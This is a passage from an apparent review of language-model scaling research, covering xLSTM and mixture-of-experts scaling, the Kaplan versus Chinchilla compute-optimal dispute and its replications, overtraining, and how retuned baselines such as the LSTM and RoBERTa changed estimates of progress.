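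They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations. This range includes the 2023 compute level that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to. The transformers followed the Llama 2 design, and the xLSTM models used the same training text and optimizer settings as the transformers. The xLSTM models had lower loss at every level of compute.

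Beck and colleagues explain the result by the compute each design needs. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its compute grows with the square of the passage length, while that of a recurrent layer grows in proportion to the length. With passages of 8,192 tokens, the saving allows a larger model to be trained on the same compute budget. For the best models at each budget, loss varied with the number of parameters in almost the same way for both designs.

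The comparison may be biased toward the xLSTM, because the shared settings came from an earlier xLSTM model and some of the researchers work for the company that develops the design. Even so, the xLSTM is recurrent and keeps up with transformers over more than four orders of magnitude, so it is unlikely that recurrence alone caused the LSTM's flatter curve. The factor of 352 is better read as the transformer's advantage over one old LSTM design, with one layer and no later refinements, since the same transformer would have no advantage over the xLSTM.

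This weakens the idea that one irreplaceable invention produced most of the historical gain. It does not show that developers could have done without the transformer in 2017, because the xLSTM appeared in 2024 and borrows heavily from what researchers had learned by training transformers.

### Whether mixture-of-experts gains grow

The partly active networks in the calculations above are called mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The model can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain over an ordinary, or dense, transformer as a constant factor of at most 2.

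Several critics consider this too low. One commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers' online summary of the paper, objected that many of the underlying studies trained both kinds of model on the same amount of text. A mixture-of-experts model needs more text for each parameter it uses, so this comparison understates its advantage. The commenter used experiments that gave each kind its best amount of text, and found a gain of 3 when one-eighth of the network is active and 6 when one thirty-second is active.

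Those gains depend on how sparse the network is, and *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that they also depend on compute. Its formula, fitted to configurations with gains below 6, correctly predicted the larger gains held back for testing. With 3.1% of the network active, it predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 operations. Forethought cites an earlier study that put the gain at 20 with only 10^20 operations, and concludes that mixture-of-experts models are a scale-dependent invention.

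Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better ways of scaling the number of experts might depend on scale, but note that these came after the period they studied, so the larger figure does not belong in a total for 2023. The larger figure matters more for the comparison with ordinary transformers, where the growth rate is zero because the gain is assumed to be constant. If the gain rises with compute, the growth rate is above zero in that comparison too.

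Theory gives some support to the lower figure. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones, if one counts only active parameters. In its analysis, choosing among the experts adds overhead that shifts the constants, and under some conditions adding experts also mainly changes the constants. The studies may disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. A developer who makes the network sparser as budgets grow will see a rising gain even if the gain at any one level of sparsity stays the same.

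### Can changes to the transformer alter the exponent?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all have the same scaling exponents. In their account, the loss from limited training is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The loss from limited width is inversely proportional to width, because the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and they interfere with one another. The loss from limited depth is inversely proportional to depth, because successive layers average out one another's errors. With the best split of compute among training time, width and depth, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), where C is total compute.

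On this theory, changes to data and architecture affect only the coefficients, so their compute-equivalent gains stay constant as scale grows. Liu and Gore show that fixed exponents fit published losses from three families of transformers well. They present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and a good fit to existing transformers cannot rule out a design that scales better. The theory agrees with the parallel curves of the retro and modern transformers. It does not necessarily conflict with the LSTM's flatter curve, because the LSTM lacks the stack of similar layers that the argument about depth assumes.

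In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report a recipe change whose benefit grows with scale. They start training with a shallower transformer and add layers partway through, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth only later. The grown model matched a standard transformer with 1.55 times less compute at 10^20 operations and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21. They project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, but describe the Muon optimizer as a constant gain of about 40%.

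This study avoids two weaknesses of the LSTM comparison. Chen and colleagues tuned a separate recipe for each design, including how its size and training text should grow with compute, so that poor settings for one design would not be mistaken for a worse scaling exponent. They also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used for fitting, and its loss matched the prediction. But the effect is modest. The projected gain grows by a factor of only 1.7 over five orders of magnitude, while the transformer's lead over the LSTM more than doubles with each order of magnitude.

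The same 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of standard tests using about a twentieth of the compute. Growing the model accounts for a factor of 1.8 at that scale, which leaves a factor of about 11 for all the other differences between the two recipes, including six years of improvements in training data.

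## Model size and training length in Kaplan, Chinchilla and the replications

The best-documented case of progress being credited to the wrong factor involves the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which together determine training compute. Between 2020 and 2022, developers put most of their extra compute into parameters, and the resulting progress seemed to come from model size. Later experiments showed that using that compute to train on more text would have improved the models more.

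### Two rules for spending extra compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.73, and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both model size and tokens should grow as roughly C^0.5.

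| Increase in compute | Parameters (Kaplan) | Tokens (Kaplan) | Parameters (Hoffmann) | Tokens (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token than small ones. They concluded that it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. At the compute later used for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, their formula gives a model of 500 to 800 billion, depending on the batch size.

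Developers followed the advice about size. The next table compares three large models from this period with Chinchilla. The last two columns give the size and text terms of the loss formula, A/N^a and B/D^b, using the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. These values are only a rough guide, because the formula comes from smaller models trained on DeepMind's text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text |
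|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

By GPT-3, limited training text already added more than twice as much to the predicted loss as limited parameters did. Tripling GPT-3's parameters, to roughly the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, lowers the predicted loss by 0.019. Tripling its training text uses the same compute and lowers the predicted loss by 0.044.

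The formula also casts doubt on how much size contributed to the progress of those years. Gopher scored 60.0% on the multiple-choice test MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, although both were trained on the same number of tokens. Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by only 0.009, so much of the 16-point gain probably came from something else, such as DeepMind's different training text.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

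DeepMind had already trained Gopher when Hoffmann and colleagues finished their analysis. The analysis implied that a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would do better for the same compute. They trained Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla took 17% more compute than Gopher by the 6ND estimate, but a fuller count raises Gopher's total to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal.

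| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

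Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Its average also exceeded the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's publication. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on Chinchilla's lower loss on standard texts, because its training data was four times as large and therefore more likely to include the test passages.

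Besides training Chinchilla for longer, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, AdamW and the more precise copy together clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore comes from these changes, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure how much.

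A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10^21 operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan's rule gave, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own estimate of the best size. The batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width were the same. The smaller model was trained on about 60 billion tokens and the larger on about 35 billion, and the smaller finished with the lower loss. The corrected formula gives a difference of only about 0.01, so choosing the wrong size raised the loss only slightly at that compute budget, though the effect is greater at larger ones.

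The formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. A developer who used 20 tokens per parameter could match Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute. Matching Chinchilla's predicted loss by adding only parameters, with the training text fixed at 300 billion tokens, would take about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute.

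Almost none of this gain came from extra compute, so it should be attributed to the training recipe. The original mistake was to treat parameter count as a measure of scale. Chinchilla has the fewest parameters of these four models, but it was trained with more compute than GPT-3 and about as much as Gopher.

### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. In the first, they trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed the loss curves and found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, C. The size of that model grew as C^0.50.

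In the second method, they fixed the compute instead. For each of nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, they trained models of many sizes, giving each one just enough text to use up the budget. Very small models lacked capacity and very large ones saw too little text, so loss was lowest at a size in between. They fitted a parabola to loss against size at each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. The best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. The exponent was 0.50 when they repeated the procedure on a different web corpus and 0.53 on computer code.

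The third method uses the loss formula. Suppose a developer makes a model 1% larger and cuts its training text by 1%, which leaves compute almost unchanged. The size term A/N^a shrinks by about a percent of itself, and the text term B/D^b grows by about b percent of itself. At the best split, the two effects cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

For Chinchilla, the two sides of this condition are almost equal, at 0.028 and 0.027. For Gopher, they are 0.017 for parameters and 0.048 for text, so 1% more text would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters. Combining the condition with C = 6ND shows that the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)). The original constants gave an exponent of 0.46.

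The three estimates agreed closely enough to contradict Kaplan's 0.73. For Gopher's compute budget, they gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best size seemed to grow more slowly at the highest budgets, so their rule might still overestimate the best size for very large models. They could check the rule against only two large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla.

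### Removing the causes one at a time

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warmup period and then lower it over the rest of training, and the final reduction lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for nearly all their runs. A model stopped after 10 billion tokens had barely begun the reduction, so its loss was higher than a run designed for that length would have reached. But Hoffmann and colleagues did not show that correcting the schedule would change the best split of compute between model size and training length.

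Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the setup step by step. They used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, two web corpora and more than 900 training runs. They started from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had corrected to the better-known 0.73 to account for batches that were too large.

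| Setup | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Cost of the final layer included | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for smaller models | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate reduction matched to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

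The first error was in how Kaplan and colleagues counted compute. They left out the cost of the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That cost is a small share of the total for a large model but can be around 90% for a very small one. Suppose, as an invented example, that parameters and tokens both grow 100-fold, so compute grows 10,000-fold and the true exponent is 0.5. If the count misses 90% of the small model and 10% of the large one, parameters appear to grow 900-fold and compute 90,000-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

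The second error came from the warmup, which Kaplan set at 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Small models at low compute budgets would have done best with less text than that, but they had to train for longer to get past the warmup. This made the best amount of text look too large at low budgets, so it appeared to grow little as budgets increased, and nearly all the extra compute seemed best used for more parameters. Porian and colleagues removed the distortion by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

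The third error was using the same optimizer settings at every scale. Kaplan's batches contained about half a million tokens, so the best small models were trained for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and an AdamW setting that controls how long earlier updates influence the optimizer. After this tuning, the exponent fell to about 0.5, and the predicted model size at Chinchilla's compute came within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

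Matching the learning rate reduction to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reproduced the Chinchilla rule with no reduction. Hoffmann's explanation was therefore mostly wrong, even though a proper reduction does lower the loss. Porian and colleagues also recovered the Chinchilla rule from measurements taken partway through their runs, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes Kaplan's result to extrapolation from early training.

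The three errors could interact, so the effect of correcting each one might depend on the order of the corrections. Porian and colleagues' results allow a check of this for the optimizer settings. Tuning them with the other two errors uncorrected lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.717, close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73. Tuning them after correcting the other two lowered it from 0.602 to 0.497. The reductions, 0.118 and 0.105, are similar, so the effect of tuning does not depend much on the order.

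All three errors mainly affected small models. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of some small models by up to 0.5, but hardly changed the loss of larger ones. Poorly tuned small models can therefore exaggerate the benefit of scale, because part of the improvement from small to large comes from bad settings hurting the larger models less. In Kaplan's study, the small models' loss was too high, but the researchers also undercounted those models' compute, and the two errors happened to nearly cancel. The curve of loss against compute was therefore about right over the range tested, although the split between parameters and tokens was wrong.

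Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that their rule for efficient training increased the amount of text so slowly that, at some compute budget, the predicted loss would fall below the minimum allowed by their separate law for text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 operations, but warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They took this point as a possible limit on what transformers could learn from text. The central estimate is only about one and a half times Chinchilla's compute, so the rule was close to contradicting the law for text at the scale where DeepMind tested it.

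### The account based on embeddings

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler explanation, mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings out of their parameter counts, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. Embeddings are the table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the loss then followed a cleaner trend across models of different depths.

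The difference depends on size. The embedding table grows in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of a model that keeps its shape grows with the cube of the width. Pearce and Song therefore wrote the total as

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and the constant comes from Chinchilla's family of models. Embeddings make up about 83% of the total when N is 1 million, half when it is 10 million and under 5% when it is 1 billion. Leaving them out therefore changes the apparent growth in size a great deal among small models and very little among large ones.

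Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counting only parameters outside the embeddings. The best size appeared to grow as C^0.78 with the corrected constants and C^0.74 with the original ones, both close to Kaplan's 0.73. Since all the curves came from the Chinchilla formula, the counting method and the small scale were enough to produce the higher exponent. A small experiment supported this: five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters gave an exponent of 0.49 when the count included embeddings and 0.74 when it did not.

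The two accounts agree on much of the explanation. In many models, the same table of numbers serves as both the embeddings and the final layer, so omitting the embeddings and omitting the final layer's compute are closely related. Pearce and Song also found that reducing the learning rate made little difference, but tuning it for each model size did matter. The exponent was 0.58 when every model used the same learning rate and 0.49 when the rate was tuned for each size.

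Pearce and Song call the way parameters were counted the primary cause of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents, and expect the other differences to have had smaller effects. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, however, including the final layer in the count closed only 38% of the gap on RefinedWeb and 48% on OpenWebText2, and the warmup and optimizer settings accounted for most of the rest. The findings differ partly because Pearce and Song explain Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, which is already adjusted for batch size, while Porian and colleagues start from the unadjusted 0.88.

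Pearce and Song generated their curves from a formula fitted to well-run experiments, so the effects of a bad warmup could not appear in them. Reproducing 0.73 this way shows that the counting could have caused the result, but does not rule out other causes. Porian and colleagues changed the training itself and used about a thousand times as much compute, so their experiments are better evidence of how large each cause was.

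Pearce and Song also explain why the two studies reported different returns to compute. Kaplan's loss falls as C^(−0.057), while the part of Chinchilla's loss above the irreducible loss E falls as C^(−0.178) with the corrected constants. The exponents describe different quantities because Kaplan's formula has no E. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to their simulated small models, they got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069. Most of the threefold difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents therefore comes from the choice of formula, rather than from an improvement in returns to compute between 2020 and 2022.

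### A replication from a published figure

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues also contained an error. Its published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. To investigate, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a figure in the paper, because Hoffmann and colleagues had not published the results of individual runs.

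The figure showed each run as a coloured dot, with position showing the model's size and compute and colour showing its loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the figure into a format that lists every dot's coordinates and colour, then matched the colours to the scale beside the plot. The scale had 256 colours, so they could read the loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five in which the model was trained on extremely little text for its size and had an unusually high loss.

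The published constants fitted these runs badly, mostly because of rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the exponent for text as 0.28, but the source file of their paper has a more precise value, 0.2849. The difference changes the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Even the unrounded constants fitted significantly worse than the best available fit.

The stated uncertainty was also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require around 600,000 training runs, while the original study probably had fewer than 500. Their own 80% interval was about 50 times as wide as the original range.

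The original researchers confirmed the cause. The program that searched for the best constants was supposed to add up the errors over all runs, but it averaged them. The averages were small enough to meet the program's stopping condition, so it stopped too early. It also stopped early each time the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data to measure uncertainty. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so every refit gave nearly the same answer.

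When the search is run to completion, the third method gives a size exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter. Keeping the five unusual runs raises the ratio to 25.6. The replication corrected the paper's most widely used formula and strengthened its practical conclusion, because all three methods now agree. It also showed that the rule is uncertain outside the tested range, since at 10^26 operations the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

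### How robust the fits are

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another inconsistency when they calculated the sizes of Chinchilla's 50 test models from the published dimensions. The results from the standard formula differed from the reported sizes in every case, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Refitting the scaling law with the recalculated sizes still gave about 20 tokens per parameter, and the ratio changed even less with compute than it did with the reported sizes.

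They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio of training tokens to parameters but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model than of a big one. Leaving out embeddings has a similar effect, so the test shows why Kaplan's way of counting skewed its results so much.

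These checks concern errors in one dataset, and the best ratio may differ for other text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. On OpenWebText2, DeepSeek got an exponent of 0.578, while Porian and colleagues got 0.518. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's researchers had to repeat some of that small corpus, which would make extra tokens less useful.

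The formula is also an approximation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the recovered Chinchilla runs with two flexible methods, a small neural network and kernel regression. Both nearly halved the formula's average squared error on held-out runs, but neither produces constants that a researcher can interpret.

*Skaling* (2026) restores the interaction between model size and amount of training text that Kaplan's formula had and Chinchilla's lacks. On one large set of runs, this cut prediction error by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. For the most distant predictions, its formula and Chinchilla's did about equally well. The rule of 20 is therefore better established than the exact formula, and the losses this section calculates from the formula are approximate.

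Choices in the analysis can also change the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) fitted scaling laws to three sets of training runs, varying one choice at a time. The fit gave a best ratio below 18 for large budgets when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. A researcher who tests only models near an expected answer can therefore end up confirming it. Starting the search from Hoffmann's published constants also returned nearly the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit.

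The same researchers surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and recorded how many gave the details needed to reproduce the results.

| What the paper provides | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
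| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen of the surveyed papers did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and differences in that counting explain much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann. Most of the surveyed papers used fewer than 50 data points, and only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Researchers found the errors in Kaplan's and Hoffmann's work because the two studies were famous enough for several groups to spend months on them. Similar errors in less prominent papers could easily go unnoticed, although the survey does not show that those papers are wrong.

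### Training past the compute-optimal point

Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls models trained well past the Chinchilla ratio deliberately overtrained, which does not mean that the extra training harms them.

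Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to reach the same predicted loss. Training it would take 7.7 × 10^23 operations, 30% more than Chinchilla, but using it would take 70 billion fewer operations per token. The smaller model would therefore need less computation in total once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use. A company with many users can easily exceed that, but a research group that trains a model only to measure its loss will not.

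Overtraining can distort estimates of progress in two ways. A small new model that matches a large old one can look like proof that size no longer matters, although developers may have used as much compute to train it, or more. Comparing training compute avoids that mistake but introduces a smaller one. The recipe for the 35-billion-parameter model in the example would appear about 23% less efficient than Chinchilla's, when its developers had only chosen to use more compute in training so that the model would need less to run. Estimates of recipe progress that rely on training compute will therefore be somewhat too low for periods in which overtraining became more common.

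## What happened when weak baselines were retrained

Replications of Kaplan's work showed that bad settings in small models can exaggerate the benefit of scale. A similar error can affect any comparison between a new model and an older one. Researchers often spend weeks adjusting the learning rate, batch size and other settings of the model they are proposing, then copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. If the new model is also larger, its size or architecture gets credit for gains that came from the tuning.

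Suppose an old model has a published perplexity of 70, and a new model with twice as many parameters reaches 60. If someone retunes the old model and it reaches 62, tuning explains 8 of the 10 points. That leaves 2 points for the larger size and the new design together.

### Retuning the LSTM

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned the LSTM and two newer recurrent designs that had beaten it. The newer designs were the recurrent highway network, which passes each token through several processing steps, and the NAS cell, which an automated search had discovered. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the amounts of several kinds of dropout, and the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. It also chose how to divide a fixed number of parameters between the embeddings and the rest of the network.

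| Design | Best published perplexity on Penn Treebank | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 62.4 (54 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

In the published results, the NAS cell's perplexity was 6.6 points lower than the LSTM's, but it had nearly twice as many parameters. After retuning at equal size, the LSTM's perplexity was 1.4 points lower. Even the 10-million-parameter LSTM beat the published NAS model, which was more than five times larger. Increasing the retuned LSTM from 10 to 24 million parameters lowered its perplexity by only 1.3 points, so size does not explain most of the published gap.

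Besides tuning the LSTM, Melis and colleagues added shortcut connections between layers and capped one of its gates. These additions were not essential, because Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) reached 57.3 with a plain LSTM of 24 million parameters in parallel work, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*. The recurrent highway network gained much less from retuning than the LSTM. Melis and colleagues suspect that its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, but they could not rule out that their own setup favored the LSTM.

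Using settings tuned for another dataset can also reverse a ranking. On WikiText-2, a 24-million-parameter LSTM with settings tuned for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3, worse than both of the retuned models it was compared with (75.6 and 69.8). With settings tuned for WikiText-2, its perplexity was 65.9, better than both.

On Enwik8, a dataset for predicting text one character at a time, the retuned designs, including the LSTM, were nearly tied. The published highway network, which its inventors had trained about ten times as long, remained slightly ahead of all of them. Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models with different random starting values and concluded that a difference in perplexity is reliable on the two smaller datasets only if it is at least about 1.0. The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell on Penn Treebank is not much larger than that.

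These results come from small networks and small datasets. In later experiments, the LSTM fell further behind the transformer as compute grew, so good tuning cannot make every old design competitive at scale.

### BERT and RoBERTa

Google's BERT was trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage and, as a second objective, to judge whether two pieces of text came from the same document. In 2019 a newer model, XLNet, clearly beat BERT with a different training objective. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) then retrained BERT's architecture with better settings and without the second objective, and gradually increased the amount of text and the length of training.

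The table compares BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models of similar size. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage or recognise that there is none. MNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 tests whether it can judge a sentence's sentiment.

| Model and stage | Text | Sequences processed, relative to BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
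| BERT, as published | 13 GB | 1 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | 3.2 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 3.2 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 9.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, still longer training | 160 GB | 16 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
| XLNet, BERT's text | 13 GB | 1 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| XLNet, more text | 126 GB | 4 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |

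On SQuAD 2.0, 5.5 points of RoBERTa's 7.6-point gain over BERT came in the first stage. Adding text without training longer contributed 0.4 points, and longer training contributed 1.7. On MNLI, the corresponding gains were 2.4, 0.3 and 0.9 points, which are similar shares of the total.

But the first stage combines several changes. RoBERTa processed 3.2 times as many sequences, and it also had larger batches, a larger vocabulary, a retuned learning rate and a new choice of hidden tokens each time a passage appeared in training. Liu and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on a smaller version of BERT, keeping the number of training steps and the batch size fixed.

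| Smaller BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Reimplemented | 78.3 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Fresh choice of hidden tokens added | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| Second objective removed as well | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 |

Reimplementing BERT, with full-length sequences throughout and a retuned learning rate, raised the SQuAD score by 2.0 points, more than the other two changes together. Removing next-sentence prediction, BERT's second training objective, helped slightly on two tests and hurt slightly on the third, although BERT's developers had reported that removing it hurt performance.

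In a separate test, Liu and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 sequences to 2,000 and cut the number of steps to keep compute equal. Perplexity on the hidden tokens fell from 3.99 to 3.68, and the MNLI score rose by half a point. With batches of 8,000, the size RoBERTa used, perplexity was 3.77 and the MNLI gain disappeared. Since none of these changes had much effect on MNLI, the extra training probably accounts for a good part of the 2.4-point gain in the first stage, but no experiment isolated its effect.

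Retraining also shrank XLNet's advantage without removing it. Among the smaller models, XLNet led the published BERT by 5.0 points on SQuAD 2.0. The best retrained BERT came within 1.6 points of it with the same number of steps and batch size, so about two-thirds of that apparent lead came from a weak baseline. Among the larger models, RoBERTa overtook XLNet on all three tests only after processing far more sequences. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that XLNet and other rivals might also improve with more tuning.

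RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture, but its final version processed 16 times as many sequences. Better settings and more training compute could therefore produce much of the gain that had seemed to come from a better objective in XLNet, so people had underestimated the effect of scale in this case.

### Comparing training objectives directly

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019) compared training objectives while keeping the architecture and training text fixed. Its model, T5, has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and the last column shows translation quality.

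| Objective | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage from its beginning | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 26.9 |
| Restore hidden tokens, as BERT did | 83.0 | 80.7 | 69.9 | 26.8 |
| Put shuffled tokens back in order | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 | 26.1 |

Restoring hidden text worked best for understanding but gave no advantage in translation. How the text was hidden mattered less. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave similar results, while hiding 50% lowered some scores. Hiding spans of about three tokens instead of choosing tokens independently raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 72.5. Raffel and colleagues concluded that developers should choose among these variants mainly by how much computation they need, because some use shorter outputs and therefore train faster.

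A later experiment showed that a second objective can help even when added very late in training. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) started from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that had learned only to predict the next token. They trained it for another 20,000 steps, using half of the examples to train it to continue a passage and the other half to fill in missing spans of various lengths. The extra training used no new sources of text and added about 0.16% to the compute.

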